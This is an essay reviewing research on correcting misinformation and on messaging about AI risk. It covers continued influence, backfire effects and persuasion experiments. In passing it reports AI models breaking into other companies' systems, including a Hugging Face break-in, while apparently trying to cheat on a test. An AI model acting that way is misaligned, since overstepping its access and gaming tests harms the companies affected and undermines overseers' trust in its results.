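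There is now little disagreement that corrections of science misinformation reduce false belief but leave some of it in place. If we divide the correction effect by the sum of the correction and persistence effects, corrections removed about 53% of the false claims' influence in the science data and 56 to 60% in the 2017 data. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of the correction and persistence effects come from different experiments. Simmons warns against citing any of the averages, since the studies behind them differ so much and some may be invalid. The confidence interval around 0.39 describes uncertainty about the average, so the effect of a new correction could easily fall outside it.

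### Why part of a false belief survives

Psychologists have several explanations for the continued influence effect, and they lead to different advice.

One reason corrections can fail is that they leave an event unexplained. People who read about an event form an explanation of what caused it. If a correction rules out that cause without offering another, they may prefer a wrong explanation to none. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only says that the claim was wrong, from a refutation, which also offers another explanation. Many studies have found that refutations work better. The usual recommendation is that the new explanation should be about as complex as the old one and explain as much.

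On this account, a correction should work less well if it says only that the AI models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did not want to be free, because readers would still wonder why the models did it. Adding OpenAI's finding that the models were mostly trying to cheat on a test would answer that question. Misconceptions without a causal story should be easier to correct. For example, someone who thinks most AI researchers expect extinction only has to replace one number with another.

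Another explanation is that the old belief stays in memory after a correction. In the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* applies to vaccine myths, the new information joins the old belief in the same network of memories and gradually weakens it. Some persistence is therefore normal, and repeating the correct information should help, but the old belief could also recover. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports experiments in which corrections no longer reduced people's reliance on false claims after a week. If this explanation is right, one article about AI will do little against an idea that people have met in dozens of films, such as the machine that turns on its makers out of hatred.

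People may also resist a correction because they want to keep the belief, perhaps because it fits their politics or they have argued for it in public. False claims also persist in experiments with invented events that nobody cares about, so motivation can't explain everything, but it could explain why real claims are harder to correct than invented ones. If so, the hardest people to persuade about AI will probably be those with a stake in being right, which could include both campaigners for a pause and investors in AI companies.

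It may be reasonable for some of a belief to persist after a correction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot cut the hospitals' power, and the utility company then denies it. The reader is certain the company would deny the rumour if it were false, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance it would deny it even if it were true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds fall from 60:40 to 20:40, or a probability of 33%. The reader has believed the denial as far as the company's record justifies, but a researcher would still count 13 points of persistence compared with people who started at 20%.

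If the reader thinks the company would deny a true rumour two times out of three, the denial lowers the probability that the rumour is true only to 50%. This matters for AI because developers are often the only ones with the evidence to correct a claim about their models, and most Americans distrust the leaders of these companies. The same correction should work better from a source with less to gain.

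People may also keep some belief in a claim because they assume that whoever made it had a reason. If so, explaining how the falsehood arose should make a correction more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested this in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* by telling some participants that the false information was a deliberate deception and others that it was an honest mistake. They found no evidence that either explanation worked better than a correction that only identified the information as false. It seems more useful for a correction to explain what really happened than how the error arose.

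No experiment has shown that one of these accounts is right and the rest are wrong, and several could apply to the same reader.

### What makes a correction stronger or weaker

Adding detail to a correction has the most consistent support. The 2017 and 2023 meta-analyses both found that detailed corrections worked better, and the American Psychological Association says the same in its statement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, a summary of the 2017 work, advises communicators to offer new information, not just label a claim as wrong.

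In the 2017 meta-analysis, detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but also with more persistence, a result the paper calls surprising. One possible explanation is that researchers tend to write longer corrections for elaborate and convincing false stories. Such a story might raise belief from 20 to 90, and a detailed correction might then lower it to 50, giving a correction effect of 40 and a persistence of 30. A simple rumour with a short correction might give 20 for each. Both numbers are larger in the first case because the false story was stronger. The meta-analyses can't confirm this explanation, because they compare experiments that differ in many ways besides detail.

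Reviews of research on conspiracy theories also disagree about whether factual corrections work. University College Cork's *Most existing methods to tackle conspiracy beliefs are ineffective, study finds* (2023) announced a review which concluded that fact-based counterarguments don't work and that encouraging critical thinking is more promising. Stasielowicz found nearly the reverse, that checking the dates, numbers and quotations in a particular theory tended to work better than teaching general rules of scepticism. His analysis compared the methods statistically across 56 samples, so it probably deserves more weight, though most of the studies in it were weak.

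For AI risk, this evidence favours a correction that gives the researchers' median estimate and the spread of their answers over one that only calls a claim about expert opinion false. But a detailed correction contains more that can be wrong, as with Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins.

In the 2023 meta-analysis, corrections also tended to be more successful when participants were familiar with both sides of the issue. Coders estimated this familiarity, which is a weaker measure than testing what participants knew. If the pattern holds for AI risk, corrections about technical matters, such as whether a model can have goals, should do rather badly, because even most of the machine-learning specialists in Field's survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Corrections about jobs might do better, since many people have heard both the warnings and the reassurances.

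Corrections were less effective where there was more **political polarisation**. AI is less divisive than climate change in the United States, at least for now. But liberals and conservatives are starting to differ in how much they worry about AI ending humanity, so a correction that works in 2026 may work less well once views on the subject have become a sign of party loyalty. Some claims are probably more polarised than others. A president supports the belief that the danger is a hoax, while the belief that AI must be conscious to be dangerous isn't obviously tied to either party.

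How firmly a correction is worded may matter too. Walter and colleagues found in 2020 that partial corrections, such as a rating on a scale of truthfulness, tended to have weaker effects. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits and More Effective…* tested corrections of scientific claims presented either as a fact-check or as a scientific disagreement, and found that the fact-check label made them more effective. This creates a temptation to overstate corrections about AI, because a writer who accurately says that experts disagree about the off switch can expect to change readers' beliefs less than one who labels the claim "false". The American Psychological Association's statement cites evidence that corrections work about equally well whether they are polite or rude, and whether they appear to come from an algorithm or another user.

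The evidence conflicts on whether **alarming or reassuring claims** are easier to correct. In the 2023 meta-analysis, corrections were more successful for negative topics. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes an experiment with the opposite result. Participants read false information about a hospital, either flattering or damaging, and 205 of them then saw a correction. On average, the false information no longer influenced their impression of the hospital (−0.01, where zero means no influence), but this average combined two opposite effects. After correction, the damaging claims still had an influence of 0.47, while the flattering ones had an influence of −0.53, as if readers held the false praise against the hospital.

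If corrections about AI work as they did in the hospital experiment, a false story about a murderous chatbot will be harder to correct than a false assurance that chatbots never deceive anyone, and a company caught giving false assurances may end up less trusted than if it had said nothing. If they work as the meta-analysis found, the false story will be easier to correct than the false assurance. Neither study is a strong basis for a prediction about AI, because the hospital study is a single experiment and the meta-analysis compared topics using the same pooled measure that caused the dispute.

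## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on correcting a specific false belief about AI risk. Researchers have tested many other messages about AI, sometimes on more than 10,000 people, but almost all of that work is about persuasion.

Persuading people differs from correcting a misconception because it means changing their opinions whether or not they were wrong to begin with. A vivid article about runaway AI, for example, may leave a reader more worried but no better informed. The persuasion experiments can show how easily opinions about AI change and what changes them, but not how many false beliefs a correction would remove.

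### Human-like language and frightening articles

Journalists and AI companies often write that a model "thinks", "wants" or "hallucinates". Critics argue that such language misleads people about what AI can do. If they are right, writers could prevent some misconceptions by choosing other verbs. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested the critics' claim on 815 Americans between January and May 2026 (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

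Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that picks what Netflix or YouTube offers next. About half got a version full of language that described the systems as if they were human. The rest got an edited version, in which "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 people read extracts about the dangers of AI, including a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety and a New York Times article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, which provided 13 measures of opinion, such as whether AI is good for society and whether people might lose control of it.

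The choice of verbs made little difference. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results were about 4 to 9 times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one (as measured by Bayes factors), and the remaining measure was inconclusive. Reading the human-like version of the text about language models also didn't lead people to use more human-like language when they described a chatbot.

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, which Hou and colleagues set at about an eighth of the scale. When they halved that, the evidence still favoured no effect on only 2 of the 13 measures for language models and was inconclusive on the other 11, so the wording could still have a small effect. They also did not ask participants whether AI systems think, feel or understand, which is the misconception the critics have in mind. The wording could give readers a mistaken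 idea of how a chatbot works without changing their answers about jobs, safety and control.

The articles about danger changed opinions. The table shows three of the measures, all on five-point scales. The last column is a simple average of the changes in the four groups that read neutral articles.

| Opinion | Before the frightening articles | After | Change | Average change with neutral articles |
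|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.19 |
| People may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.54 |

A five-point scale spans four points, so a fall of 0.40 is equivalent to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The Bayes factor for that fall was 147,324, which leaves little doubt that opinions changed. For safety testing it was about 37. Both figures compare the same people before and after reading, with no control group. Something other than the articles' content is unlikely to have contributed, though, because people who read neutral articles became slightly more positive on both measures.

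The last row seems to show that people worried less about losing control of AI after reading about catastrophes. The probable reason is that Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time. The first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off, which is much harder to agree with. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read about the dangers. The frightening articles therefore probably did increase worry about control, although the paper's own before-and-after test was inconclusive. (The questions about safety testing changed too.)

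The paper also reports "strong evidence" that the frightening articles led people to describe chatbots in more human terms, but the Bayes factor was only 2.67, within the range the researchers treat as inconclusive elsewhere.

A much shorter message may have much less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed Americans a single sentence about AI's promise or its dangers, sometimes with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither sentence, 59% after the positive one and 55% after the negative one, even though it mentioned the end of humanity.

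A May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans used mock news articles of about 400 words and found larger effects. People who read about AI's risks rated its likely impact on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than a control group that read only a definition of AI, or about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. An article about the benefits raised the rating by 0.40, or about 7 points out of 100. These numbers may be too high because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so the people who remained in the other two groups may have been more attentive or more interested in AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) similarly compared positive and negative messages about AI's environmental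 effects.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on superhuman AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

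*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' estimates, before and after the event, of the existential risk from AI if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

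The median rose from 50% to 70%, a shift of only one answer range. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" appears as a rise of 20 percentage points.

People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
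| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people who lowered their estimates, so it provides almost no evidence about experts. The rest of the pattern is clearer, and it makes sense that people react less to an argument they have already heard. But the pattern differs from the 2023 meta-analysis of science corrections, in which corrections tended to work better when people were familiar with both sides of an issue. Newcomers may be easy to persuade and hard to correct, although a single talk is weak evidence that they are easy to persuade.

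The study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have given the answer they thought he wanted, though the survey was anonymous. They also measured opinions on the same evening, when the talk was fresh.

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, with the average rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than just become less sure. That may be so, but a good speaker can make an audience more confident even when the speaker is wrong.

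### Extinction headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' complaint that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain.

Each group of participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The experiments tested persuasion, but unlike the Harvard study, they had random assignment and a control group.

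The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to 6 to 7 points out of 100. When people in the third experiment rated the same thing on a ten-point scale, the headlines raised ratings by only 0.31, equivalent to about 3 points out of 100, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

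Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Only the second experiment suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. Those who had read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, those who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

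This is good evidence that an individual reader can worry about both. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because Hoes and Gilardi measured ratings, and one person's ratings can all rise together. Time in parliamentary committees and space in newspapers are limited, so extinction warnings could still displace other subjects there. But the result is reassuring for anyone who wants to correct complacency about catastrophic risk, since doing so is unlikely to make readers complacent about everything else.

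### What people say would make them act

Campaigners usually want to prompt action as well as concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

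Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The paper concludes from this that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but the test can't show that. People had to choose between messages, so one of the six themes would have come last even if all of them influenced people. The test also had no comparison group that saw no message, so it couldn't measure whether the messages about existential risk had any effect.

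The ranking might also look different with other messages, since each theme had only three. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been around zero. One or two poorly written lines about extinction could have lowered that theme's score too.

All four authors work for organisations involved in advocacy, campaigning or policy advice, and the paper openly argues for mobilising the public. It isn't obvious that this biased the result, because many AI safety campaigners joined the cause out of fear of extinction and would presumably have wanted that message to do best. The paper's explanation, that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture dangers they have never faced, comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

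In July and August 2026, Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and leaving possible future catastrophes until the end. According to Engagious, this order works across all four groups. However, reactions in a focus group don't show what people believe afterwards. A message could have tested well even if participants left thinking that OpenAI's models broke out because they wanted to be free.

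People's stated intentions also don't reliably predict what they will do. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy, and offered people real petitions. Nearly 43% said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but about 3% did.

That experiment mainly compared political messages. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

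The balanced statement increased demand for intervention, but people who read either that statement or the optimistic one were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition than other participants. A correction that changes policy views may therefore not be enough to produce political action.

### Why a rise in concern is not a rise in accuracy

These experiments measured how far opinions moved, but none measured whether people ended up closer to the truth. The results therefore don't show that the public can learn about AI risk. Even if the risk is real, people who became more worried after reading frightening articles may not have become better informed.

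In the May 2024 experiment, one 400-word article made people expect better things from AI and the other made them expect worse. Both articles persuaded readers, but they can't both have brought the average reader closer to the truth.

A group's members can become less accurate even when their average concern moves in a direction someone thinks is right. Suppose two people guess what probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment the median AI researcher gave in 2023. The correct answer is 5%, but one person guesses 1% and the other guesses 40%. Both then read a frightening article and raise their guesses by 5 points, to 6% and 45%.

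| | Guess before | Guess after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 1% | 6% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Second reader | 40% | 45% | 35 points | 40 points |
| Average | 20.5% | 25.5% | 19.5 points | 20.5 points |

The first reader's guess is now nearly right, and the second's is further off than before. An experiment that reported only the average guess would show a 5-point increase but not the growth in the average error. Telling both readers the correct figure would lower the average guess, because the second reader's guess is so far above it. Anyone who measured success by how much concern rose would call that correction a failure.

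In 2023, a group that campaigns on existential risks ran an early set of surveys on AI and extinction. It showed news articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, and asked them before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, but the surveys had no control group. The campaigners also counted any increase as greater awareness and any decrease as no effect, so they would have recorded no effect on someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 20%.

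The Harvard study has a different problem because it asked a question with no known answer. Attendees' estimates started at around ten times the researchers' 2023 median and rose further after the talk. The rise doesn't show that the talk misinformed them, because the 2023 figure is out of date, the Harvard question assumed that companies would face little outside interference, and the probability of extinction is contested, so most researchers could be wrong about it. But it doesn't show that the talk informed them either. If Kestin and Soares had asked something with a checkable answer, such as what most researchers estimate or whether a model has ever acted against its developers' instructions, we would know whether the audience had learned anything.

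Some methods of raising concern may work by making people's beliefs less accurate, even when they use true stories for a good cause. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, which news stories linked to his conversations with a chatbot. They say that people who can easily recall such a case will tend to think these deaths are more common than they may really be. They still consider such stories useful for drawing attention to AI, "regardless of how common they may be".

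The same reasoning applies to reassuring messages. If a company's advertisement makes readers less afraid of AI, it may have corrected a misconception or created one. Researchers can only tell which by asking readers about claims that can be checked.

### The closest things to a correction

A few experiments come closer to testing a correction, though mostly on jobs rather than catastrophic risk. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment. They then gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs, which reduced their concern on average.

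In an earlier version of the study, released in 2022, Arntz and her co-authors specify that they told people automation has no net effect on employment because it creates as many jobs as it destroys. People's reactions depended on what they already believed about the future of work. The effects on policy preferences also varied, and sometimes went in opposite directions for different people.

Whether this counts as a correction depends on what participants believed. The information corrected the mistaken belief that research had found large overall job losses from automation. But it couldn't show that a forecast of future machines destroying jobs was false, because the evidence was about earlier technology. A fall in concern doesn't show which of these beliefs participants held. The first version also predates ChatGPT, so the finding may not apply to people who have since watched a chatbot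 do part of their job.

Another experiment on jobs found that people barely reacted to forecasts about AI. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which participants read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no date. People given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than people given the 2060 date. Anil Menon, a professor who worked on the study, concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

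Readers who ignored the date may have been sensible rather than stubborn, since a date attributed to unnamed experts is weak evidence. People may respond more to research than to predictions, or more to reassurance than to alarm, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports an experiment that more clearly tested a correction.

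The conference paper tests whether correcting people's beliefs about how likely automation is to affect their own jobs changes their economic anxiety and policy views. Its public summary gives no results. The risk to a particular job is also an estimate, so even this experiment relies on figures that may be wrong to correct people's beliefs.

Battiston and colleagues measured a misconception about AI but did not try to correct it. Before showing anyone a political statement, they asked how large language models work and paid people for correct answers. Only 24% chose "prediction techniques" over a predefined set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Random guessing would have produced 33%. The question has a checkable answer, although someone who knows that engineers took inspiration from the brain might object to the options. The researchers could have tested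 a correction by telling a random half of the participants the right answer and looking for a change in their views on AI, but that was not the purpose of the study.

Field's reading test, which barely changed AI experts' opinions, also looks a little like a correction. One of his texts was an extract from "Myths and Moonshine", in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell explains why he worries about advanced AI. The baseline text was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. But experts disagree about the statements they rated, such as the claim that we can always turn AI off, so a change in either direction would have been persuasion rather than correction. With about 22 readers per text, Field could reliably have detected only differences of about *d* = 0.85 or more between two texts, which is more than twice the average effect of correcting a false claim about science.

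Messages about what scientists agree on may be the most promising model for AI risk, because surveys can check what experts think. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments based on the gateway belief model, in which learning that scientists agree on something makes people more likely to believe it themselves, and then more likely to support action. The messages increased people's sense that scientists agree, which in turn was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI, more hope and more support for AI research. The effect on support was indirect, and such an effect can appear even when average support hardly changes. The messages were also about beneficial uses of AI, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a message about its dangers.

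Research on climate change gives a better idea of what such a message can do. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus reduced misperceptions of that consensus by a *d* of 0.47. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 12 points. Belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10, and worry rose by 0.05, or about 1 point. The message didn't directly change support for public action.

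If messages about AI work the same way, telling people what experts think could correct their beliefs about experts while barely changing how afraid they are. Such a message would also be harder to write than one about climate change, which only has to say that climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet. A message about AI researchers would have to give both their low median estimate of existential risk and the wide spread of their answers. Nobody has yet tested whether readers can take in both without remembering the message as either "experts say we're safe" or "experts say we're doomed".

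## Whether repeating a myth in order to refute it strengthens it

A writer who corrects the belief that experts agree AI will wipe us out has to mention that belief. Some readers may later remember it and forget that the writer called it false. Psychologists worried about this for years, and several guides to debunking told communicators to repeat myths as little as possible. Most experiments since then suggest the worry was unfounded, although a correction may still backfire among people who distrust its source.

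### Two ways a correction could backfire

In worldview backfire, a correction threatens something people care about, such as their politics, so they look for reasons why it must be wrong and end up more convinced of their original belief. Suppose somebody who has campaigned for years against AI companies reads that the models that broke into other firms' systems did not want to be free. She might recall times when AI companies misled the public, and become more convinced that the models did want to be free.

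Familiarity backfire requires no strong feelings. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A correction that repeats a myth therefore pushes belief in two directions:

change in belief = boost from repeating the myth − reduction from refuting it

People may forget the refutation sooner than they lose the vague sense of having heard the claim. If so, that familiarity could eventually lead them to believe the myth more than if nobody had corrected it.

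The two kinds of backfire need different remedies. Leaving out the myth should prevent familiarity backfire, but it would do little for the campaigner, who might listen only to someone she doesn't see as an opponent. Worldview backfire should appear immediately among people committed to the belief, while familiarity backfire should grow over time and be worst for claims people hadn't heard before.

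### Weapons in Iraq

Nyhan and Reifler made worldview backfire famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story. In it, President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students got a version that also said an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and no active programme to make them.

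Everyone then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so a few answers made a large difference. For example, the percentages would fit 6 out of 19 conservatives agreeing without the correction and 9 out of 14 with it. If three of those nine had disagreed instead, the share would have been 43%. The statement also included an explanation for the missing weapons, so a conservative could accept that nobody had found any and still agree that Saddam must have hidden them.

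Nyhan and Reifler did not say that corrections always backfire. They expected people to give up even a belief that suited their politics once the press and the public widely regarded it as discredited, and they reported evidence of this from a second experiment on Iraqi weapons in spring 2006. Many people remembered only the finding that corrections can backfire, which was more surprising.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect on a much larger scale. Across five experiments, they showed more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, people mostly did not respond to the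 corrections.

An earlier draft of Wood and Porter's paper had found one exception. Poynter (2016) reported that when they had tested 36 issues on 8,100 people, a correction backfired only on the belief about Iraqi weapons. A simpler wording of the same correction did not backfire. One false positive in 36 tests would be unsurprising, but since it involved the same belief as the original finding, the effect may have been real and dependent on wording. Even then, plainer wording could have avoided it.

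### The flyer that few people could read

The evidence for familiarity backfire began with experiments by Skurnik, Schwarz and their colleagues. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes one, published in 2005, in which older adults were more likely to misremember a myth as a fact if the researchers had told them several times that it was false than if they had told them once. This happened only after three days, and not in younger adults.

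The more famous experiment used a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine more negatively than people who had not seen the flyer. Skurnik and Schwarz's team never published their manuscript on the experiment, so other researchers know the result mainly from a summary in a 2007 book chapter. Even so, *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a paper on building support for childhood vaccination, presents it as an established finding.

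Misremembering some myths as facts isn't enough to show a backfire. Suppose a reader believes six out of ten myths before she reads a flyer correcting them, and half an hour later misremembers three of them as facts. She has forgotten part of what she read but is still better informed than she was. The 2005 study couldn't show a backfire because it had no comparison with what people would have believed without the correction.

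When Cameron and colleagues tested the flu flyer again in 2013, they measured people's knowledge beforehand and a week later. According to Ecker and colleagues, every version of the message reduced misconceptions. The flyer with myths and facts did best, and the versions that presented only facts, as the guides recommended, did worst. One possible reason is that readers who see the myth next to the fact notice the conflict and update what they believe, while those who read only the fact may never connect it with the myth.

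### Testing claims that people had never heard

Familiarity backfire should be most likely when people first meet a claim in its correction, because a first encounter adds the most familiarity. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this with 1,718 people and a set of obscure claims, some true, such as that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn, and some false. They made the corrections as forgettable as they could by marking each false claim with only the word "FALSE" and a red cross.

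A week later, participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to answer questions that tested whether they relied on the false claims in their reasoning. People who had never seen the claims or the corrections answered the same questions.

| Experiment | Never saw the claims | Saw only the corrections, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Second | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Third, with an easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
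| Third, with a hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

In the first experiment, the corrections backfired slightly, by the equivalent of about 3 points out of 100. This effect appeared only in the reasoning questions. When asked directly whether they believed the claims, the two groups gave almost identical ratings. The second experiment repeated the procedure with more people, and the effect disappeared. In the third, people had to remember patterns of dots while reading the corrections. The hard version should have made the corrections even easier to forget, but they still did no harm, and with the easy version they helped. Across the experiments, the reasoning scores were about nine times more probable if corrections made no difference than if they did.

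The paper concludes that the advice never to repeat a myth was "unwarranted". Ecker and Lewandowsky had helped write some of that advice. They still recommend against needless repetition, because mentioning a myth a second or third time makes it more familiar without making the correction clearer.

The experiments on standalone corrections mentioned earlier, published in 2023, tested a total of 1,156 people using invented news reports. In one report, a football club left its star player out of a match. Some readers were told that a failed drug test was not the reason, although nobody had told them that it was. In the first two experiments, such denials did not make readers more likely to blame the denied cause, either immediately or a week later. A third experiment, which included denials that readers had reason to doubt, had mixed results.

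### Vaccines and urine in the beer

Vaccine myths are a harder test than trivia because people care about them. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, gave students in Edinburgh and Naples either an unrelated text or one of three kinds of pro-vaccine material, including a booklet that contrasted ten myths with facts. A week later, students who had read the booklet appeared to believe more strongly that vaccines cause autism and side effects, and were less willing to vaccinate a future child. The study had 120 participants in four groups and measured each outcome with one question.

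*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated the study with 380 people in Britain and seven questions per outcome. It used the same myths and facts, and added a version that labelled each myth as a myth but gave no facts, which should have been the most likely to backfire. Neither version increased misconceptions at any point, even among people with the strongest doubts about vaccines. The version with facts reduced worry about side effects and belief in the link with autism immediately after reading. The version without facts had no clear effect, so labelling a myth without an explanation seems safe but may achieve little.

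Nothing in the replication changed people's willingness to vaccinate. Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that their British participants may have been less hesitant about vaccines than the students in the original study, and that their study could have missed small effects.

False stories about companies are a closer match to false stories about AI developers. *Familiarity backfire effects?* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which 4,337 people rated the accuracy of true and false news about companies from 1 to 4. One false story was that workers at the Corona brewery urinate into the beer.

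The fourth study imitated a fact-check that reaches people before the rumour does. Participants saw some stories twice, and for some people the false ones carried a warning label the first time but not the second. The results show both parts of the equation above:

- People rated false stories they had not seen before 2.10 on average.
- A second viewing raised this to 2.31 if neither viewing had a label, so repetition added 0.21.
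- If the first viewing had a label reading "false", the rating after the second was 1.77, so the label took away 0.54.

The label more than offset the repetition, leaving belief 0.33 points lower than for an unfamiliar story, or about 11 points on a 100-point scale. A "disputed" label roughly offset the repetition, with a rating of 2.05. When the viewings were three days apart, both labels more than offset it. For a contested claim about AI, an honest writer may only want a label that cancels the effect of repetition.

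Nibat and colleagues also found a possible harm from spreading a myth, even with a correction. In their second study, participants who had read no news rated their feelings about well-known brands at 5.45 out of 7. Those who had just read a false story about a brand for the first time, already labelled "false", rated the brand 3.76. The procedure may explain part of this gap, because people rated each brand right after reading its story, in a series of two dozen unflattering stories, half of them true. Still, a correction could persuade people to reject a lurid story about an AI model and yet leave them feeling worse about AI.

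### When an unsteady answer looks like backfire

Nibat and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of familiarity backfire. Six found it, seven did not, and two had mixed results. The evidence for it is weaker than this count suggests, because two of the six had no comparison group that saw no correction, and another is the vaccine study that failed to replicate. Noise in people's answers can also produce an apparent backfire.

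Suppose that each time people answer a survey question, their answer is equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high. Researchers count anyone whose answer rises by at least 2 points after a correction as a case of backfire. If nobody's belief changes, a third of people will still meet that definition. If the correction lowers everyone's true belief by 1 point, one person in nine will meet it, even though the correction worked on all of them.

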